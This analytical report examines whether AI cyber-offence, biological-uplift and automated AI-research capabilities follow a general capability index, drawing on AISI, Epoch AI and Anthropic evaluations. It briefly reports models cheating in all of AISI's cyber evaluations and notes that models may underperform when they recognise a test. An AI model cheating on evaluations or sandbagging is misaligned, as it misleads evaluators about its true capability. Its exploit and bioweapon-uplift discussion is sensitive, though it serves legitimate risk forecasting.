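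Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account because they don't know what was in the training data. If accurate, the account rules out a dedicated cyber programme as the cause, but not extensive training in related skills. Finding and fixing bugs is part of ordinary programming, so a company that trains heavily on programming could raise cyber skill well above skill in medicine without using any security tasks. Burnham's "contingent" explanation, in which skills improve where developers spend money, therefore remains possible.

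### Cyber time horizons

The length of tasks that models can complete is a better measure of long-run pace because it doesn't depend on the general index. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

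Two other estimates of the doubling time come from outside government. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 analysis of five benchmarks. A later analysis by Lyptus Research used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. The table compares both estimates with AISI's calculation of METR's trend for software tasks.

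| Estimate | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Peters, cyber | June 2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, cyber | November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| METR, software | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months |
| METR, software | Since late 2024, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months |

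Before Mythos Preview, little evidence suggested that cyber capability was improving faster than software engineering. At these rates, cyber horizons would grow almost sixfold in a year on AISI's tasks and software horizons about sevenfold on METR's. The difference is within the error of the estimates. When AISI left out one model at a time, its doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The faster growth in Lyptus's estimates since 2024 is also consistent with the general trend, since the ECI and METR's horizons both began rising faster that year.

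Within three months, AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 months, so a forecast based on the November figure would soon have greatly underestimated progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The size of the break is uncertain because the tasks had become too easy for the models. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. These results can show that the models exceeded the trend, but they can't put a reliable upper limit on their time horizons.

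Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software trend shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. If METR's series has about eight earlier models spread evenly over the period, this change implies that Mythos Preview was one to three months ahead of the software trend. Its lead on the Cyber ECI was larger, at 7 months, although the lower bound of the interval for that lead is 3 months. This is some evidence that the jump was larger in cyber than in software generally.

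Horizons from different studies shouldn't be combined into one series. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in mid-2025, and Lyptus found about three hours for the best models of February 2026. Combining these results would imply nearly five doublings in eight months, while each study's own trend predicts fewer than two. The discrepancy is most likely due to the set-up, as Peters gave each model only one attempt at a task.

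### How much the token budget matters

A model with a larger token budget can work for longer, check its results and recover from mistakes. AISI reports that until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed cyber results because most models soon got stuck. It has since found, in work with the security company Irregular, that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

The effect on time horizons is large. The AISI figures below come from *More compute, more capability*, and the last row comes from The Decoder's report on Lyptus.

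| Measurement | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier | About 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
| AISI, one recent model | About 40 minutes (2.5 million) | About 4 hours (50 million) |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.1 hours (2 million) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |

An increase from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's February pace. The choice of budget can therefore shift a forecast by more than Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend. A developer that bases its safeguards on low-budget tests could be a year late in defending against an attacker willing to pay for long runs.

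A larger token budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the cyber trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. An expert would take about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. But Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more within the 2.5-million-token limit, so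 its advantage must come partly from needing fewer tokens.

Larger token budgets also help outside cyber. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, and larger budgets raised mathematics and academic results by about 22%. On a test of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. As budgets grow, cyber performance could therefore improve more than performance in fields where checking is harder, even if developers never favour cyber in training.

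### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw and then developing an exploit for it. The evidence for a jump in the ability to develop exploits is strong. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to its results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a set of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on which Anthropic reported complete success. In separate analyses of real software, Anthropic also found that the model often achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which earlier models rarely managed.

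It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations then rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

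Some results suggest that earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is only partial evidence, because recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, provides a stronger test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding issues than the earlier tools.

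Other users were more impressed. Mozilla compared the model with elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These companies received free credits from Anthropic, so they are not neutral. In a private Anthropic test that combines finding flaws with exploiting them, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. That comparison doesn't depend on Glasswing spending, but it doesn't measure the two skills separately.

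Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. This could still matter a great deal in practice because people need less time to check the results.

Results on different cyber tests had already diverged before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, the model did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests whole operations. Its general score of 155.9 was near the top at the time. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. With a slope of 0.1, going from 2% to 29% would take a rise of about 30 points in the general score, or more than two years at the usual pace. The slope is probably much steeper, but nobody could have estimated it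 while nearly every model scored zero.

### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so their safeguards are easy to remove. Defenders have until these models catch up with the best closed models to prepare. If cyber skill followed general capability, open models should lag closed ones by about as much in cyber as on the general index.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
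|---|---|
| General ECI, October 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| General ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI cyber tests, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI cyber tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus cyber horizons, early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber ECI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Taken at face value, the figures put open models two or three months further behind the frontier in cyber than in general capability. The general figures come from Epoch AI and its later update, and the latest cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

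Much of that difference may come from how the lag is counted. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months, not four. In the table behind the 4-month figure, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The closed frontier passed that level between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Kimi K2.6 was five to eight months behind. Measured this way, the general lag is about as long as the cyber lag.

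The choice of benchmarks could also contribute to open models' longer lag in cyber. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks. AISI's cyber tasks are private, whereas the general index relies heavily on public tests. Open models also trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which is unrelated to security. The longer lag in cyber is therefore weak evidence that cyber is a separate ability.

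The lag between open and closed models also varies across cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, the best open model that AISI had tested by mid-2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only a model from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated network "The Last Ones". AISI gives the simulated network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also doesn't know whether GLM-5.2 stopped making progress because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long task.

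AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wider gap for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it completed none of the 41 exploits, while the most cyber-capable models completed 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", it completed the network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

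The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a possible cause. If the stronger models refuse to write exploits, a developer could copy much of their general ability but not this skill. But CAISI had earlier found that Kimi K2 Thinking made only modest gains over a previous Chinese model in both cyber and mathematics, so weak progress was not limited to a skill that closed models might refuse to demonstrate.

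### Results since the summer

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic reports that the model is far ahead of Opus 4.8 in exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, it completed 36.7% of its runs, up from 29.2%. The gain over Mythos Preview looks more like ordinary progress after a jump than another jump of the same size, though only two months separated the two models.

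In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 29 October, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open model, developed working exploits for six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, without human help and at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier by six to seven months on the Cyber ECI, so a lag of that length doesn't mean that open models are harmless.

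The general index has since jumped too. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 is roughly five months ahead of the general trend. Mythos Preview's lead in cyber was therefore not unusually large by the standards of the general index, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

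By late November 2026, AISI had not listed a newer cyber doubling time. In July, it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If models cheat more as they improve, part of the rise in their scores could come from cheating rather than skill at the intended task. Evaluators need to remove successes achieved by cheating before fitting a trend.

### Whether cyber has its own trend

The April jump was too widespread to be explained by new benchmarks or higher token limits alone. AISI used the same tasks and the same 2.5-million-token limit as before, and both models still exceeded the trend. Before testing the stronger version of Mythos Preview, AISI had already judged the model to be a step up in a field that was improving fast.

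But new benchmarks may have made the jump look larger than it was. Much of the 7-month lead comes from tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which few models have taken and most do badly on. Ho and colleagues found with the general index that a fit can overestimate the difficulty of such tests, which gives too high a score to a model that does well on them. Leaving those benchmarks out would not show the true size of the jump, because the older ones are too close to saturation to separate the best models.

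There is less evidence for a lasting cyber trend faster than the general one. Cyber and software horizons had been doubling at similar rates for more than a year before April, and the two models that broke the cyber trend came out within about two weeks of each other. For the trends to be separate, cyber residuals would have to keep growing from one generation to the next. That growth would show up in time horizons on longer tasks, but not in the Cyber ECI.

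A purely general jump doesn't fit perfectly either, because GPT-5.5 was ahead in cyber without being ahead in general. The most likely explanation is that both models improved most at programming and long autonomous work, which cyber tasks depend heavily on. The general ECI averages those skills with others that improved less. If so, an index built from programming and agentic benchmarks would forecast cyber capability better than the full ECI. Researchers could test this with Epoch AI's data.

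A forecast based on past cyber results would not have avoided the error. Mythos Preview's 7-month lead is over the cyber trend itself, so someone extending that trend in February 2026 would have expected Mythos Preview's level of cyber capability in about November. Testing versions of the model during training offered the best chance of earlier warning, but even that would have given an incomplete picture, since the early version of Mythos Preview was only about as good as GPT-5.5.

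## Biological risk and automated AI research against the general trend

A cyber test can end with a working exploit, which is close to what an attacker needs. Tests in biology and AI research are further from the outcomes that matter, which are whether a person succeeds in a laboratory and whether a company develops new models faster. A forecast from the general score can therefore fail if test scores in the domain stop following the general score, or if they follow it closely but the real-world outcomes don't change as predicted.

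### Biological knowledge and troubleshooting

Scores on knowledge tests closely follow the general capability score. Ren and colleagues found this for WMDP's hazardous biology questions, and *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more recently found a similar pattern. It tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, of which only 304 concerned specific hazards. The models' ranking on those 304 questions correlated at 0.93 with their ranking on the whole set. Hazardous knowledge seems to come with ordinary scientific knowledge, although 265 of the 304 questions were about chemistry.

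Newer models generally answered more biology questions correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 66.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, scoring 78.4% when the older Opus 4.5 scored 84.7%. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer, and both Opus models returned many empty replies in another part of the study, probably because of a safety filter. A stricter filter on Opus 4.8 could have lowered its score without any loss of biology knowledge.

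The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to measuring practical skill. Experts wrote its questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories, and experts who take it average about 22%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects approximate scores of 30% for GPT-4o, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general capability score, allows a rough comparison. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and GPT-5.5 has 158.2, so their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) imply a slope of about 0.054 log-odds per ECI point. If that slope held, a normal year of general progress would raise a VCT score of 52% to about 70%. The same slope predicts a score of about 44% for Claude Opus 4.5, which has an ECI of 152. It scored about 38%, a shortfall equivalent to roughly four ECI points, or a little under four months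 of progress.

That shortfall may reflect a difference between companies. Scores for Anthropic's models rose steadily, from 35% for Opus 4 to 38% for Opus 4.5 and 42% for Opus 4.6. A slope based on two models is only a rough estimate, but these scores don't suggest that virology troubleshooting has diverged from general progress.

Specialised models could weaken the link between general scores and biological capability. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open model with 32 billion parameters that competes with larger models at software engineering. In Meta's tests of biological knowledge and the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, the model did no better than three other open models. A general score based mostly on programming would probably have overestimated its biological capability. However, small models tend to know less, so the model's size may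 explain the result just as well as its training.

### Novices in a laboratory

Neither kind of test involves a person doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. The trial randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received no technical guidance, and the models had no safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

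Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059).

So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

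Participants with AI also got further before failing. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is some evidence of real help, because a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be alarming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect reliably. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is well below that, so Hong and colleagues can rule out a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions. They can't rule out a doubling, which could still matter if many people tried.

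In a related survey, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, overestimating the first figure by nearly a factor of two and the second by a factor of five. Even accurate forecasts of biology test scores would not have prevented this error, because it lay in predicting how a model's knowledge would affect a person's results.

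The models did cause some of the difficulty. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. More capable models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so this part of the gap could shrink as general scores rise.

Other obstacles had more to do with the users and the work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching a technique can be more useful than reading about it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, although those who were struggling may have asked for more help. Better user training or a better interface could increase uplift without changing the model or its general score.

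### Forecasting uplift for later models

Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial. GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks, is 24 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

One trial measures uplift at roughly one level of general capability. Forecasting uplift requires knowing how it changes as that level rises, which takes at least one more trial with the same tasks and newer models. Even two trials might not be enough. If the second trial's interval were as wide as the first's, its estimate would have to be about 2.4 times as high, or a 3.5-fold uplift, for the difference to be statistically clear.

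Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from public benchmarks. Their proposed equation is

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift, the B's are a model's benchmark scores and the β's are weights estimated from past trials. Developers could then save human trials for spot checks and for models with a high predicted uplift. The difficulty is that every trial adds only one or a few values of U. With five trials and five benchmarks, the equation could fit the past results perfectly and still predict the next one badly. A general score would reduce the number of weights to estimate, which is a good reason to use one here.

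Anthropic has compared several generations of models, but it had experts grade written plans instead of testing laboratory work. According to Anterola and colleagues, plans scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 as the level of concern. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 scored 7 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

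Mythos Preview reversed the decline. Plans written with its help contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, according to the online summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. The decline with Opus 4.6 could be noise, since the trials were small and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for them. They also point out that a model may underperform if it recognises a test. These results don't establish that uplift has its own trend, but they show that a forecaster can't assume a few more points on a general capability score will add a predictable amount of uplift.

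### Why uplift could stay low and then rise quickly

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into a chain of stages. Some depend mainly on information, while others depend on materials, hands-on skill or getting past safeguards. The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a simplified chain has three stages, with chances of success of 80%, 10% and 10%. The overall chance is 0.8%. If AI supplied all the missing information and raised the first chance to 100%, the overall chance would rise to only 1%. If it instead doubled the two lower chances, the overall chance would quadruple to 3.2%.

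General capability could therefore rise for years with little effect on the overall risk, then have a large effect once it began to help with the difficult stages. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the earlier years would underestimate the later risk, even if general capability kept rising at the same pace. Laboratory automation could cause such a change by turning some physical work into instructions for a machine. Specialised tools for biological design could also raise risk, and a general score for language models would not measure their progress.

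A single chain of stages can also understate the risk. If someone has two independent ways of completing a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, there is a 19% chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues consider the number of alternatives at each stage unsettled.

They contrast these uneven results with cyber, where they say success rises regularly with model capability. They attribute this finding to experiments by Folkerts and colleagues on "The Last Ones", the simulated network that AISI also uses. But elsewhere in the paper they say these experiments show a regular rise with the token budget, with gains of up to 59% when the budget goes from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Improvement from giving one model more tokens doesn't establish a regular trend from one model to the next.

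The listed results for different models aren't regular either. Three models released between November 2025 and February 2026 did not complete the whole attack on the network in any of 35 runs. In April, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 11 for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for both April models.

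Forecasters have one clear advantage in cyber, because researchers can simulate whole attacks and count the successes. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the full chain, has been checked by several groups and still leaves room for better models to score higher. They also note that deliberate biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline. A forecaster could test a prediction of VCT scores within weeks of a model's release, but has no comparable way to test a prediction of attacks.

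### Knowledge, refusals and severity

A model's public risk also depends on whether it gives hazardous help when asked, which Jin and colleagues measured separately from knowledge. Another model pressed each of the 12 models for such help over five rounds of conversation, and a judge model scored how well they resisted. On a separate set of 200 questions, the researchers recorded how often each model gave no help, and the judge scored the severity of the other answers.

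Models with similar knowledge could differ widely in resistance. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resisting pressure and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and resistance, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between resistance and severity. These figures are very uncertain because the sample is so small. The interval for the correlation between knowledge and resistance runs from 0.02 to 0.88.

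Combining response rate and severity into one score can hide important differences between models. GPT-3.5 answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, and the rest averaged 77.1. Multiplying each model's severity by the share of questions it answered gives nearly equal scores of 69.6 for GPT-3.5 and 69.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A safeguard that made models refuse more often would address GPT-3.5's main weakness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers were also more severe when it did respond.

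The stronger argument against a single score is that a developer can change one part of the risk without changing the others. When Jin and colleagues counted only conversations in which Opus 4 returned no empty replies, its resistance score fell from 89.9 to 69.4, so much of the apparent resistance seems to come from a filter outside the model. A company can switch such a filter on or off overnight, so no measure of the model's general capability could predict its effect. Jin and colleagues argue against a single score partly because the measures have different units. That reason is weaker, since a risk model can combine frequency and severity, as the multiplication above does.

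The judge's scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute risk. On a sample that three human experts also graded, the judge scored resistance 24 points higher and severity 18 points higher than they did. But its ranking of the answers was broadly similar to theirs, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63.

### Looking for acceleration in a general index

The general score can also help show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Systems that greatly speed up this research should produce better models sooner, so Anthropic looks for acceleration in its own version of the ECI. Faster progress in virology, by contrast, would probably not change the ECI much.

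According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but few results link it to the public data, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. To measure acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores have risen twice as fast since the split.

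For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Anterola and colleagues made a similar calculation using scores they read off Anthropic's plot, and estimated that Anthropic's models had previously gained 16.4 points a year.

| Starting model | Gain to Mythos Preview | Time between releases | Annual pace | Ratio to earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
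| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 134 days | 43.6 points | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 points | 61 days | 53.9 points | 3.3 |

The shorter the later period, the more the ratio depends on one model and its release date. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio from Opus 4.5 would have been 1.8 instead of 2.7. The date Anthropic's own researchers got access to a model would be more informative, but companies don't always publish it.

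Forum readers disagreed about whether the jump would last. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that the jump started a faster trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was within about one point of it. However, Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

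Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires that progress has doubled compared with what people would have achieved without much help from AI, and that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Acceleration alone doesn't meet the threshold, because more staff, more computing power or an unusually good idea could also steepen the index.

Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview jump to human research. The forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. Some staff had credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but those claims did not hold up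 when Anthropic examined them.

The timing supports part of this explanation, since Mythos Preview could not have helped with research that Anthropic completed before the model existed. Anterola and colleagues point out that this also makes the slope test backward-looking, because if a model greatly accelerated research, the effect would first appear in its successors' scores.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Deciding whether the company has crossed its threshold therefore depends heavily on what caused the acceleration, which can't be determined from the index.

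Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies use the same threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the earlier pace would add 12 months of extra progress, the same as doubling the pace for a year. By their calculation, Mythos Preview fell well short of this threshold. They suggest also checking for changes in computing power, but argue that such rapid progress would justify extra precautions whatever the cause.

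### What Anthropic's system cards concluded

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its AI research threshold, but was less confident than it had been about earlier models. The model had saturated all the automated research tests. In an internal survey, one of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

The next assessments relied partly on comparisons with Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research capabilities but not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. The company also found no dramatic acceleration due to AI.

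Comparing Opus 5 with a stronger model, Mythos 5, is reasonable if the assessment of Mythos 5 was sound, but an error in that assessment could carry over to Opus 5. The commentary *Claude Opus 5* complains that Anthropic still makes these judgements with saturated tests and that there is little sign of better ones. The tests can still show that a model lacks an important skill, but a perfect score is no evidence of a margin of safety.

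### Research led by AI

Anthropic also estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside rater might have reached a different figure.

The general trend alone would not have predicted that rise. The ECI normally gains about 7 points in six months. If leading a piece of research were like solving a benchmark task with a slope of 0.1, that gain would raise the share from 1% to only 2%. Reaching 26% would take about 35 points, or two and a half years of general progress.

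Anthropic's models gained more than the general trend. Fable 5.2, released almost a year after Opus 4.5, scores 22 points higher on the public index, compared with the usual gain of 14. About three of the 22 points brought Anthropic level with GPT-5.2, the leading model at the end of 2025. One company can therefore accelerate more than the frontier, but even this faster pace would not come close to explaining the rise from 1% to 26%.

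Many research tasks may have been similarly difficult, so a modest improvement could have let Claude lead many of them at once. Anthropic may also have given Claude better tools or more responsibility. Or Claude may have done work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people continued to lead 100 projects and Claude added 35 small ones, it would lead 26% of the total without replacing anyone.

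A large share of work also doesn't imply an equally large acceleration. Suppose the 26% had previously taken 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly. If the remaining work took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to save half the original time, or people would have to do the remaining work faster.

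In Naam's reading of OpenAI's record, the length of research tasks that models can complete inside the company has stayed roughly flat even as the ECI has risen. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's figures, because the two companies measure different things. A model can lead a larger share of the work by taking over hundreds of short experiments without getting better at a project that takes a week.

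A horizon could also look flat because researchers may give models harder or less clearly defined tasks as the models improve, which keeps the success rate the same even though the models are more capable. A company could check for this by giving every new model the same set of old tasks. If the horizon stayed flat on those, the likely explanation would be that long research projects need something that most benchmarks don't test, such as deciding which experiment is worth doing.

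The general ECI can stay near its trend even as a company automates its research, because it measures how released models perform on benchmarks, not how the company divides its work or how long a research project takes. Automation might also have increased the amount of research without increasing the rate of useful discoveries, especially if computing power limits how many experiments a company can run.

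In biology, the main gap appears to be between models' test scores and what people achieve with the models. In AI research, the general trend itself may have changed at Anthropic, and it is also uncertain how much capable models speed up research. A company could measure this effect with a randomized trial like that of Hong and colleagues, randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without its newest model and comparing how quickly they produce results that other researchers can reproduce.
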